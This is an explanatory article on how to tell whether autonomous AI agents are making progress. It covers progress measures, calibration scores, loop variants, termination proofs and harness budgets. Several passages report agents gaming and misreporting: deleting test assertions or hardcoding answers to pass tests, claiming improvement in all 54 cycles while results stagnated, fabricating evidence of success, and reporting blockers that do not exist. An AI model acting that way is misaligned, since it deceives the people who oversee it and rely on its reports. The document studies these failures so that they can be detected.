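# How an autonomous agent can tell whether it is making progress

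## What progress means, and why activity does not show it

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Today it is usually a language model that uses tools to read and edit files, run commands or operate other software, and that sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Such agents can work for hours on a single task, and an agent can keep taking plausible actions all that time without getting any closer to its goal. A person checking on it sees files changing and commands running whether or not it is making progress. The methods for telling whether it is come from program verification, planning theory, statistics and machine learning, and they do not all measure the same thing.

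### An invented example: twelve failing tests

Suppose a coding agent has 100 steps to make 12 failing automated tests pass in a software project. A step is one action, such as editing a file, and the response to it. A run is one attempt from start to stop, and its record is the log of its steps. The budget is what the agent may still use, here 100 steps at the start and 60 after the fortieth. The state is the condition of everything the agent is working on, including files and installed packages that it has never looked at. The agent sees only the outputs of its own commands and has to infer the rest. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents, makes the same distinction by letting its checking program read the state but giving the model only the history of what it did and observed.

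The number of steps an agent has taken is a poor guide to how its run is going. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on 500 real software bugs in *Beyond Resolution Rates*. On one bug with a one-line fix, two agents took 37 and 36 steps. The first made a single edit and solved the task. The second edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

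Across the whole collection, a run's length is not a reliable sign of success or failure. Each of the 19 agents took longer on the tasks it failed than on those it solved, by 14 to 112 percent. But hard tasks take longer whatever the outcome, and when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs of the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. That comparison mixes stronger agents with weaker ones, and the stronger ones tend to spend more steps on checking, so greater length isn't a good sign either.

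### Two measures of progress

Work remaining is the amount still to do before the agent meets the goal, in some stated unit. In the example the unit is a failing test, so the count starts at 12 and has to reach 0. Ma and colleagues use the same idea in the form of a fraction:

progress in a state = (acceptance checks that pass in that state) / (all acceptance checks)

If 5 of the 12 tests pass, progress is 5/12 and 7 tests remain. Reading a file does not change this measure, and an edit that breaks a passing test lowers it. The measure also distinguishes between failed attempts. Ma and colleagues give the example of a request to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off all other alarms. One attempt reads the list of alarms and declares the job complete. Another moves the alarm and switches off one of the others, but leaves one on. Both attempts fail, but the second passes two checks and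 the first passes none.

The units can differ in difficulty. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) mentions the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the radii. Raising the score from 1 to 2 is trivial, but raising it from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record. The twelfth test may likewise take more work to pass than the first eleven combined.

Success probability is the chance that this agent, working as it usually does, will reach the goal from its current state with its remaining budget. Suppose we copied the state at step 40 a thousand times and let the agent use its last 60 steps on each copy. If 600 copies succeeded, the probability would be about 0.6. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) defined the progress of a step in mathematical reasoning as how much the step changes this chance. They also showed why it matters which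 solver continues after the step. A very strong solver can succeed after a good step or a useless one, and a very weak solver fails after both, so the good step doesn't register as progress with either solver.

Nobody runs a long task a thousand times to measure how often the agent succeeds, so the probability of success has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on what the estimator has seen. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes this dependence in its definition, which is the probability that the agent succeeds given the information available when someone asks.

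The work remaining can shrink while the success probability stays the same. Suppose the success probability is 0.6 at the start, and the first six tests are routine, so the agent fixes them by step 50 in almost every run. At step 50, the work remaining has halved, but the success probability is still 0.6 because fixing those tests was expected and all the risk lies in the second half. In general, the average of the possible later estimates, each weighted by its probability, must equal the present estimate. *Martingale Score* (2025) states this as an expected change of zero, and *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) derives it from the law of total probability.

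Good news can raise the estimated probability of success only if it was not certain to come. If the example is changed so that one run in five falls behind in the first half, and those runs succeed one time in ten while the rest still succeed six times in ten, the starting probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. Reaching step 50 on schedule then raises it to 0.60. An agent whose stated probability rises in every run as the tests pass is making a mistake.

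In the opposite case, the agent also has six failing tests and 50 steps left. Suppose the failures share one cause, which is equally likely to be in the parser or the date library. A repair takes 30 steps, so the agent has time for only one, and it works nine times in ten if it addresses the true cause and never otherwise. If the agent guesses the cause and starts at once, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it first spends 10 steps finding the cause, it still has 40 left for the repair, and its chance is 0.9. If it checks in one run out of three and guesses in the other two, its success probability at step 50 is (0.9 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.6, as before.

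Now take a run in which it does make the check and rules out the parser. Ten steps go by, no test turns green, and the probability has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. (It need not always rise. Had the parser been the easier repair, ruling it out would be bad news, and still worth having, since it saves 30 steps on a repair that could not work.)

### Four ways to be stuck

An agent is stuck when its current approach has little chance of reaching the goal from its current state within the budget. Whoever runs the agent must decide how low that chance has to be, and the decision will depend on what each step costs. Getting stuck is common. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) classifies between 42 and 49 percent of three models' failures as "get stuck midway".

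The plainest form of activity without progress is repetition, where an agent keeps running the same command and getting the same error. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines repetition as making the same tool call with identical arguments for three or more turns in a row, and reports it in 12.4 percent of one model's samples and 28.9 percent of another's. A loop suggests that an agent is stuck, but some agents recover. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13 percent of the easy tasks and recovered in 62 percent of the tasks where it looped.

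An agent can also wander, doing something different at every step without adding anything. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives a precise test for models that search through possibilities. A step is necessary if removing it would break the path, lose a solution or lose a dead end that the search had ruled out. Returning to a place already explored is therefore not a necessary step.

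They also calculate how much careless search lowers the chance of finding a solution. If an agent searches a tree of two-way choices, *d* levels deep, with one solution at the bottom, it finds the solution with probability *q* to the power *d* − 1, where *q* is the chance that it does not overlook a branch at a given choice. For *q* = 0.9, that is 66 percent at depth 5 and 14 percent at depth 20, so the same carelessness does much more harm on a long task than on a short one.

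Agents may waste more steps by wandering than by looping. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on 2025 models and looked at what the agents did once a run was past recovery. In 24 percent of the runs, the agent kept repairing the wrong cause, for a median of 21 more steps. These runs account for 39 percent of all wasted steps, while runs in which the agent kept to one unsuccessful strategy account for 29 percent.

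Sometimes the agent can't proceed because a file is missing, a service is down, it lacks permission, or two of the 12 tests require contradictory results. Zhao and colleagues trace 8.8 percent of the decisive errors to such outside blockers. Agents also imagine blockers that don't exist. One agent in Zhao and colleagues' collection read the message "sudo: not found" as a lack of permission and created the requested directory somewhere else, when the message meant only that the sudo program was missing.

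The fourth way is to improve only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. The coding agent might delete the assertions in the 12 tests, or write code that returns the expected answer for exactly those inputs. The number of failing tests would drop to zero, but the software would be as broken as before. This run would look the best on a chart of work remaining. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a small pilot in which one agent repeatedly revised its work while simulated users that the agent could not see measured the result. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured result stayed flat or got worse in 56 percent of them.

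### Stuck with this approach, within this budget

Planning theory makes the definition more precise. A policy is a rule that picks the next action in each situation. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, Otsubo (2024) calls a state a dead end for a policy if that policy has no chance of reaching the goal from it, and simply a dead end if no policy has any chance. The older standard model allowed for policies that never reach the goal, but it assumed that the goal is reachable from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) point out this assumption in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. It prevents the model from describing an aircraft that may crash in a storm.

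The agent's next step depends on this difference. If the fault is in the date library and the agent keeps rewriting the parser, changing its approach will get it unstuck. If two tests contradict each other, no approach will work, and the agent should stop and report the contradiction. Failures of approach seem to be frequent. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analyses 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro, 38 of which involved settling too early on a poor strategy.

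The budget matters just as much. In the example, the agent has time for a 30-step repair at step 50 but not at step 75, so by then it is stuck even though the files and the six failures are the same. Agents also differ in how long they stay productive. On the hacking exercises in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most models had stopped solving new ones after about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still doing so after 800. A hundred calls without a solution would therefore be a bad sign for most of those models but only weak evidence that DeepSeek v4 Flash is stuck.

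A run can keep improving and still be a poor use of the budget. Liu and colleagues gave four agents up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to work on open-ended problems. Solutions kept getting better, but the gains eventually fell below what fresh, independent attempts would have achieved with the same number of tokens. Such a run is not necessarily stuck by the definition above, but restarting would be a better use of the remaining tokens.

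### Being stuck, having the evidence, saying so

Evidence about a run can come from the structure of the task, the record of the run, or the agent's own judgement. Structural evidence is the strongest when it is available. For example, a loop may have a variant, which is a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever. The record contains scores, actions and outputs. The agent's judgement is its answer when someone asks how the run is going.

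Whether an agent is stuck, whether it has the evidence to know, and whether it says so are separate questions. Half of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated contained the decisive error by step 7, and half were past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble came at a median of about step 16. "Past recovery" is a judgement in hindsight, meaning that no recovery followed. In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed silently at step 2. The agent built a whole website in the wrong place, and no error appeared until step 23. An agent that reports good progress at step 15 of that run is honestly mistaken, and it would need a better check to correct the mistake.

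Other agents had the evidence but did not use it. Error signals appeared in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones. Before the point of no return, agents responded to at least one such signal in 92 percent of the successful runs, compared with 37 percent of the failed ones. In 26 percent of the failed runs, the agent presented fabricated evidence of success, mostly once recovery was no longer possible.

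Studying the last question alone requires settling the other two in advance. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 invented scenarios in which the model receives a user's request and the output of a tool that has already failed, so it does not have to discover the failure itself. Under an ordinary instruction to be accurate and helpful, six models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8 percent of their responses. For the three models tested first, these claims came mostly from scenarios in which the user forced a choice or asked the model to hide the failure, and were near zero under neutral wording.

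### Scoring an estimate of success

Judging an estimate of success takes two separate standards. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the predicted thing happens: of the runs given 0.7, about 70 percent should succeed. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate the runs that succeed from those that fail. Three scores are usual:

- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn successful run has a higher estimate than a randomly drawn failed one, with ties counting half.
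- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where success is 1 and failure 0.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated and actual success rates, taken over groups of similar estimates and weighted by group size.

In this example, ten runs of the 12-test task each get an estimate at step 50. Runs 1 to 5 will all succeed, but only one of runs 6 to 10 will.

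| Estimator | Runs 1–5 | Runs 6–10 | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Estimator A gives every run the overall success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which run to stop. Estimator B separates the runs well. Of the 24 ways to pair a success with a failure, it ranks 20 correctly and ties on 4, which gives an AUROC of 22/24. But it greatly overestimates the weaker group, assigning 0.7 to runs of which one in five succeeds. AUROC cannot detect this error because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, raising every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged. Current agents can be this overconfident. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, an agent that solved 22 percent of its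 tasks predicted 77 percent.

The Brier score responds to both qualities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard way to split it, into a penalty for poor calibration, a credit for separating the cases, and a fixed term for the overall success rate. For B that comes to 0.13 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.21. Estimator C keeps B's ranking and corrects the numbers, so the penalty vanishes and 0.08 remains. (With real data one would fit the correction on other runs, and on many more than ten.)

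Suppose the operator stops every run whose estimate at step 50 is below 0.5. Using C, the operator stops runs 6 to 10, which saves 250 steps but also ends the one run among them that would have succeeded. B ranks the ten runs in the same order, but its lowest estimate is 0.7, so an operator using B stops none of them.

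## Proving that a loop must finish

Some procedures come with a guarantee that they will end, which anyone can check before running them. According to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, Alan Turing presented a paper called "Checking a large routine" on 24 June 1949, at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. Turing wanted a second person to be able to check a program without redoing the programmer's thinking. To show that the program would stop, the programmer would supply a quantity that keeps decreasing as the machine runs, and the checker would only have to confirm that it decreases.

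Turing's example was a routine that computes a factorial by repeated addition, with one loop inside another. Wiedijk points out in *A large routine* (2016) that the short paper already contained both main ideas of modern program verification, the invariant and the variant. An invariant is a statement that stays true at every pass of a loop, and a variant is the quantity that falls. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, rewrote the routine for a present-day proof checker. In that version, the outer loop raises a counter r from 0 to n, and its variant is n − r. For n = 5, the variant goes 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

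Robert Floyd generalised the method in 1967, so that the quantity no longer had to be a number. In a 1976 textbook, Edsger Dijkstra turned the method into a way of writing programs, in which the programmer chooses the quantity first and then looks for a loop body that lowers it.

### Why a falling quantity forces an end

An order is well-founded if no sequence in it can go down forever. The whole numbers from zero up are well-founded, but the integers and the positive fractions are not. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and falls by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, falls at every step but always stays above 1.

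A variant is a function V that assigns a value from a well-founded order to each state of the program, such that

V(state after a pass) < V(state before it)

for every pass the loop can make. The proof that the loop ends takes two lines. Suppose that it ran forever, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then V(s₀) > V(s₁) > V(s₂) > … would go down forever, which a well-founded order does not allow.

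If V is a whole number, its starting value also limits the number of passes. A loop whose variant starts at 7 can make at most 7 passes, because each pass lowers the variant by at least 1.

For every deterministic loop that ends, the number of passes remaining is a variant. That number does not help prove that the loop ends, because nobody can compute it without already knowing that it does. A proof needs a variant that one can read off the current state, and finding one takes skill.

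A loop can also finish without succeeding. A loop capped at 100 passes has an obvious variant, the number of passes left, and it will stop whether or not it has done anything useful. Verification therefore distinguishes partial correctness, which means that any result the program gives is right, from total correctness, which means that the program also always finishes.

### A loop that looks worse before it ends

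Consider this loop, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use as their running example:

while x is above 0: x becomes x − y, then y becomes y + 1

Starting from x = 3 and y = −2, it makes six passes.

| Passes made | x | y | Two-phase variant (−y, x) | Lexicographic variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | (1, 5) | (2, 5) |
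| 2 | 6 | 0 | (0, 6) | (1, 6) |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | (−1, 6) | (0, 6) |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | (−2, 5) | (0, 5) |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | (−3, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | (−4, 0) | (0, 0) |

The loop stops when x reaches 0 or less, but x alone is a poor measure of progress. It doubles in the first two passes and is back at its starting value after five. If y starts at −100 instead, x climbs from 3 to 5,053 and doesn't drop below 3 until the 202nd pass, which is the last. Someone watching only x would see no improvement on the starting value for 201 passes, even though the loop was certain to finish.

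The simplest kind of variant is linear, of the form f = ax + by + c with fixed numbers a, b and c. Li and colleagues show that no such function works for this loop. One pass lowers f by

(ax + by + c) − (a(x − y) + b(y + 1) + c) = ay − b

and this has to be positive for every x and y from which the loop can make a pass. If a is positive, ay − b is negative when y is far enough below zero. If a is negative, the same happens when y is large. That leaves a = 0, where the drop is −b, so b has to be negative. But then f = by + c falls below zero once y is large enough, and x may still be far above zero at that point, with many passes to go.

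The argument depends on allowing every starting point. The expression 3 − y would work as a variant if the loop always started from x = 3 and y = −2, but you would have to run the loop first to know that 3 was the right number.

Splitting the run into phases does work. While y is zero or negative, −y falls by 1 at each pass, however x changes. Once y is positive, x falls at each pass. Li and colleagues write this as the multiphase variant (−y, x). A multiphase variant is a list of quantities, one of which is active at each pass. The active quantity is at least zero when the pass begins and falls during the pass. All the quantities before it in the list have dropped below zero and stay there. When the last quantity is also below zero, the loop must have stopped. In the table, −y is active for the first three passes and x for the other three.

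A lexicographic variant is a list of numbers compared the way a dictionary compares words, by the first place where they differ. For this loop, the first entry is 1 − y while y is zero or negative and 0 once y is positive, and the second entry is x. The second entry rises twice, but the list still goes down at every pass because a rise in a later entry doesn't count if an earlier entry has fallen. No entry may go below zero while the loop runs.

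Nested loops nearly always need this. In Turing's routine, an inner counter s runs from 1 up to r, and then r goes up by one and s starts again. For n = 4, in Wiedijk's version of the code, the pair (n − r, r − s) runs through (3, 0), (2, 1), (2, 0), (1, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0), and each pair is below the one before it. Longer lists are common too. *How to Verify a Turing Machine with Dafny* (2026) uses four entries to prove that a machine always stops when it tests for a power of two by repeated halving. (Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier.)

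Lexicographic orders can prove that a loop ends without giving a limit on how long it takes. For example, a loop might run while x and y are both above 0, and on each pass either lower x by 1 and set y to any whole number, or lower y by 1. The pair (x, y) falls in this order on every pass, so the loop ends. But no whole-number variant exists. If one had the value 50 at x = 2 and y = 1, at most 50 passes could follow, yet the first of them can set y to 1,000, which allows 1,000 more.

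Mathematicians measure such descents with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers to infinite values. The computer scientist Byron Cook credits Turing with being the first to formally connect ordinals to program termination (*Dr Byron Cook*, Redgate interview).

### Covering any number of passes

The entries of a lexicographic variant can be hard to put in the right order in a large program. In *Transition Invariants* (2004), Podelski and Rybalchenko showed how to prove that a loop finishes without ordering them.

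Podelski and Rybalchenko's method uses relations, which are sets of pairs of an earlier and a later state. A relation is well-founded if no infinite chain of states has every consecutive pair in the relation. For example, "x was above 0 and has gone down" is well-founded when x is a whole number. A transition invariant is a relation that contains every pair of reachable states in which the later state follows from the earlier one after one or more passes through the loop. Podelski and Rybalchenko proved that a program terminates if and only if it has a transition invariant that is a finite union of well-founded relations.

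For the loop with the free choice of y, two relations are enough: "x was above 0 and has gone down" and "y was above 0 and has gone down". If any pass in a stretch of the run lowered x, then x is lower at the end of that stretch, because x never goes up. Otherwise every pass lowered y, so y is lower at the end. For the earlier loop, where x rises and then falls, one can use "y was at most 0 and has gone up" and "x was above 0 and has gone down".

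The union must cover every sequence of passes, not only single passes. Suppose each pass either lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1, or does the reverse. The same pair of relations covers each single pass, because every pass lowers x or y. But from x = 5 and y = 5 the loop can go to (4, 6), back to (5, 5), and repeat this forever. The cover fails over two such passes because neither number has gone down. Similarly, an agent that repairs one test by breaking another, and then repairs the second by breaking the first, fixes a test at every step but ends with the first one failing again.

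The proof that covering all stretches is enough uses Ramsey's theorem. Suppose a run goes on forever and the union consists of the relations T₁ to Tₙ. Each pair of an earlier and a later state in the run belongs to at least one of these relations, so we can colour the pair with one it belongs to. There are finitely many colours, so by Ramsey's theorem the run has an infinite subsequence whose pairs all have the same colour, Tₖ. The states of this subsequence form an infinite chain in Tₖ, which contradicts the assumption that Tₖ is well-founded.

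The method works only with finitely many relations, because the theorem needs finitely many colours. For example, a counter can go up forever even though infinitely many well-founded relations together cover every stretch of its run. There is one relation for each number n, "from n to something larger", and it is well-founded because the counter can leave n only once.

Dropping the order makes checking harder. A tool can check a lexicographic variant by examining a single pass, but a transition invariant must hold over any number of consecutive passes. To handle this, verifiers commonly add code that saves a copy of the variables at an arbitrary pass and compares it with the variables at every later one.

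### When the steps are random

A program may toss coins, call an unreliable network or depend on something else that behaves differently each time. Often no quantity then falls at every step, but one may fall on average. Let V be a quantity that is never negative, and suppose that at every step before the end, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of V after the step is lower than its present value by at least e, where e is a fixed positive number. Then

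expected number of steps ≤ (starting value of V) / e

Such a V is called a ranking supermartingale. (A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one.)

To see why the bound holds, leave V unchanged once the process has ended. Step t + 1 then lowers the average of V by at least e times the chance that the process is still running after t steps. Adding up the first n steps gives

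0 ≤ average of V after n steps ≤ V₀ − e × (sum of those chances)

where V₀ is the starting value. So the sum can't exceed V₀/e, however large n becomes. And the sum of the chances that the process is still running after 0, 1, 2, … steps is exactly the expected number of steps.

For example, suppose a loop starts with a total of 0 and each step adds a random amount, spread evenly between −1 and 2, until the total is above 10. The average step adds 0.5. The last step begins at 10 or below and adds at most 2, so the total never exceeds 12, and V = 12 − total is never negative. V starts at 12 and falls by 0.5 per step on average, so the expected number of steps is at most 12 / 0.5 = 24.

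The average length is above 20, since the total ends above 10 and gains only 0.5 per step. Choosing V = 10 − total instead would give 20, which is wrong because this V drops below zero on the last step.

The fixed minimum e also matters. If the steps are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average gain is zero. The total still eventually passes 10 with probability 1, but the expected number of steps is infinite. An honest estimate of the chance of success has the same defect when used as a measure of descent, because its expected change is also zero.

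One also cannot take e from the record of a run, because the condition has to hold in every state the process can reach. A process may gain 0.5 per step over its first hundred steps and then reach a state from which it gains nothing. Establishing the condition therefore requires knowing how the process works.

Even when all the conditions hold, the bound is on the average number of steps, so a single run can take much longer. By Markov's inequality, the bound also limits how often this happens. If a process takes 24 steps on average, the chance that a run takes 240 or more is at most one in ten.

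### What the halting problem rules out

Turing had also proved, in work published in 1937, that no method can decide for every program and input whether the program will halt. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H returns yes, D loops forever, and if H returns no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong and cannot exist.

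Deciding whether a program halts on all inputs is even harder. Panigrahy (2010), in *Can we know the Whole Truth?*, explains that no single checker can accept a termination proof for every program that terminates. Each system of axioms misses some of these programs, and there is always a stronger system.

Goodstein sequences show that a procedure can provably end and still take too many steps for any agent to finish. To build one, you write a number in powers of 2, with the exponents in powers of 2 as well, then change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. Next you change every 3 into a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 4, the sequence goes 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps rising for an immense number of steps. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, by assigning each term an ordinal that falls at every step. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic,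 the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is too weak to prove this. From 4, the number of steps has more than 121 million digits, so an agent working through that sequence would be stuck in practice, because no budget covers the remaining steps.

Turing's result rules out a method that always gives a correct answer, but it allows a sound one, which returns "yes" only when it has a proof that the loop finishes and "unknown" otherwise. A tool that always returned "unknown" would also be sound, so a tool's usefulness depends on how often it can return "yes". By 2011, termination provers could already handle moderately large industrial programs such as Windows device drivers.

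### Letting a language model propose the variant

Older tools search for variants by fixing a template, such as a linear expression, and solving for its coefficients. They fail when the loop has no variant of that form. RAINFALL, which Li and colleagues presented in October 2026, has a language model propose the variant and a conventional verifier check it.

RAINFALL marks four places in a C program where the model may add code. The model uses them to declare variables for the old and new values of the variant, save the old value at the start of a pass, compute the new one at the end, and assert that the value has fallen and has not become negative too early. RAINFALL then runs three checks. It compares the program with the original to confirm that the model changed nothing else. It tests whether the assertions include everything a termination proof needs. Finally, UAutomizer, an established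 verifier, tries to prove that the assertions hold on every possible run. If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to five times.

Li and colleagues illustrate the checks on the loop with x and y, using three faulty answers:

- The model changes "x − y" to "x − 1" in the program itself. Then x alone is a valid variant, and every assertion holds, but for a different loop.
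- The model proposes (−y, x) and leaves out the assertion that x must fall in the second phase. A loop in which x grew forever could satisfy what remains.
- The model proposes (−y, x − 2). UAutomizer finds the counterexample x = 1, y = 1, where both entries are already −1 although the loop still has a pass to make.

Only the last of these errors takes real reasoning to catch. The other two prove the wrong thing, and a verifier that checked only whether the assertions were true would miss them. Li and colleagues counted rejections for 170 programs, where the comparison with the original caught 3 errors, the completeness test 16 and UAutomizer 5.

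With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, 302 of them at the first attempt. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of the 2026 Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), proved 311. At least one of the two tools succeeded on 346, so PROTON's older methods proved termination for 13 programs that RAINFALL missed.

All 358 programs terminate, so the figure of 333 measures how often RAINFALL finds a proof. The other 25 results are "unknown", not errors. Li and colleagues looked at nine failures and found three in which the model's variant was valid but UAutomizer needed more than the 60 seconds allowed to confirm it.

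The test programs are also small, with a single loop each, and the models may have seen them in training. Earlier exposure would inflate the success rate but could not make a false proof pass.

On the 170-program set, RAINFALL proved that 163 programs terminate with GPT-5.5, 161 with DeepSeek and 138 with Qwen-Plus, and every proof passed the same checks. A weak model takes more time and leaves more programs undecided, but its proofs are no less reliable, so nobody has to trust the model or know how it arrived at its suggestion. The same would be true of an agent that proposed a variant for its own task, if something outside the agent could check every step.

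Trusting the result then means trusting the checker and its description of the program. Li and colleagues, like most work in this field, treat x and y as mathematical integers of unlimited size. On a machine with 32-bit integers, starting the loop at y = −100,000 would push x towards 5 billion, more than twice the largest number that fits, and the proof does not cover what happens after x overflows.

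### Proofs that a second tool can check

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. One remedy is for a verifier to output a witness along with its verdict. A witness is a file that records the verifier's argument so that a different tool can validate it. SV-COMP introduced witnesses in 2015, but no standard format could express an argument for termination until *Transition Invariants Revisited* (Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld, 2026) added one. SV-COMP adopted the format for a demonstration category in 2026, in which 11 verifiers produced termination witnesses and 4 validators checked them.

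The format must express every kind of termination argument in one language, and Beyer and colleagues chose transition invariants. A variant V becomes the statement that V is lower now than it was in any earlier state at the same point in the program. For a lexicographic variant, the statement is that some entry has fallen and no entry before it has risen.

Nested loops need more care. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an inner loop that raises y from 0 until it reaches x, inside an outer loop that lowers x by 1 each time. The natural variant for the inner loop, x − y, can rise between visits to the head of that loop. It is 1 when x = 3 and y = 2, but 2 when the program later returns with x = 2 and y = 0. The witness therefore has to use the condition that either x − y or x has fallen.

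To test the format, Beyer and colleagues had four verifier set-ups produce witnesses for programs known to terminate. At least one validator confirmed 98, 97 and 96 percent of the witnesses from three set-ups, and 74 percent from the fourth, which used the verifier Goblint. Goblint's witnesses contained about 12 invariants per program, although most of the programs had no more than two loops, and the validators mostly ran out of time or memory. So an unconfirmed witness is another "unknown", and a proposer has a reason to keep its proofs short.

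Those percentages include confirmations by validators built on the same tool that produced the witness, which is weaker support than agreement between different tools. Of UAutomizer's 482 witnesses, a validator built on UAutomizer confirmed 444. The most successful validator built on a different tool, CPAchecker, confirmed 362. CPAchecker working alone had found no termination proof for 167 of those 362 programs.

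## Giving an open-ended task a measure that must fall

Nobody can prove that a language model's next edit will bring a task closer to its goal, so something outside the model must ensure that an agent's variant falls. The simplest variant is the number of steps left in the budget. If the budget is 100 steps, the harness, the program that gives the model its task and carries out its tool calls, refuses a 101st. As with any capped loop, this guarantees that the run will end but not that it will succeed.

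### Loops without a working budget

Some agent software lacks even this guarantee. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a search of 6,549 agent software repositories for "infinite agentic loops". The search tool, IAL-Scan, reads the code without running it. It builds a graph of which operations can lead to which others and looks for cycles. The graph includes links that agent frameworks create without a visible loop in the code. IAL-Scan reports a cycle if an agent can reach it, repeating it costs money or adds to the stored data, and no effective limit applies to it.

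IAL-Scan found 340 candidate cycles, which GPT-5.5 filtered down to 74. The researchers read the code for these and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. Seventeen were retries without a cap, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. A failure counted as confirmed if the code allowed the loop to continue without a limit, whether or not anyone had seen it do so.

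The 47 projects make up 0.7 percent of the collection. The true share is probably higher, because two other methods found 7 failures that IAL-Scan missed. The search also left out loops whose lack of progress isn't visible in the code.

Two of the confirmed cases show that a loop can have an exit condition but no limit on how many times it repeats. A planner in the LiteRAG project requests a plan from a model and retries whenever it cannot parse the answer. An assistant published by NVIDIA repeats its request whenever the model returns an empty answer, each time adding a line to the conversation that asks for "a real output". Both loops stop once the model gives a usable answer, but nothing guarantees that it will.

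A limit can also be in the wrong place. Limiting an inner agent to 20 turns does not bound the whole run if an outer loop can restart it any number of times. Hou and colleagues recommend limiting turns, retries, repairs and the size of the message history.

### A pair of counts for the twelve tests

A measure of progress has to count something in the task itself. Suppose the 12 tests fail because the project is moving to a new date library, and three modules (separate parts of the code) still use the old one. Converting a module can break tests that used to pass, so the number of failing tests may rise while the work is going well.

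We can measure progress with the pair (modules not yet converted, failing tests), compared lexicographically, which means by the first entry that differs. Converting a module then lowers the pair even if more tests fail. The harness measures the pair after every round of up to 10 steps.

| Round | What the agent did | Modules left | Failing tests | 21 × modules + tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 12 | 75 |
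| 1 | Converted a module | 2 | 15 | 57 |
| 2 | Repaired six tests | 2 | 9 | 51 |
| 3 | Converted a module | 1 | 11 | 32 |
| 4 | Converted the last module and repaired tests | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Repaired the last four tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test count rises in rounds 1 and 3, but the pair falls in every round. A harness that tracked only the test count and stopped at the first rise would have ended this run after round 1.

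The number of modules can fall only three times, and between those falls the number of failing tests must fall, so the run must end. But as with other lexicographic variants, the pair alone does not bound the number of rounds in advance. The first conversion left 15 failing tests, but it could have left 1,500, which would allow up to 1,500 more rounds before the next conversion.

Limiting the second entry does bound the length of the run. If no more than 20 tests can fail at once, then 21 × modules + tests is a whole number that falls every round, as in the last column, because converting a module subtracts 21 and newly failing tests add at most 20. The run can therefore last at most 75 rounds, or 750 steps. The 100-step budget is a tighter limit, but the agent can tell from the pair after only 10 steps that a round achieved nothing.

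For the guarantee to hold, the harness needs a rule for a round in which the pair does not fall. The strictest rule undoes the round's changes and ends the run. Every run then ends either at (0, 0) or with an unsuccessful round, and the proof does not establish which. In program verification, someone proves beforehand that every pass lowers the variant, whereas an agent's harness can only check after each round whether the pair fell.

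### When the measure rises or stands still

Ending the run at the first unsuccessful round would stop many runs that could still succeed. The harness can be more lenient and keep the guarantee, as long as it limits each exception.

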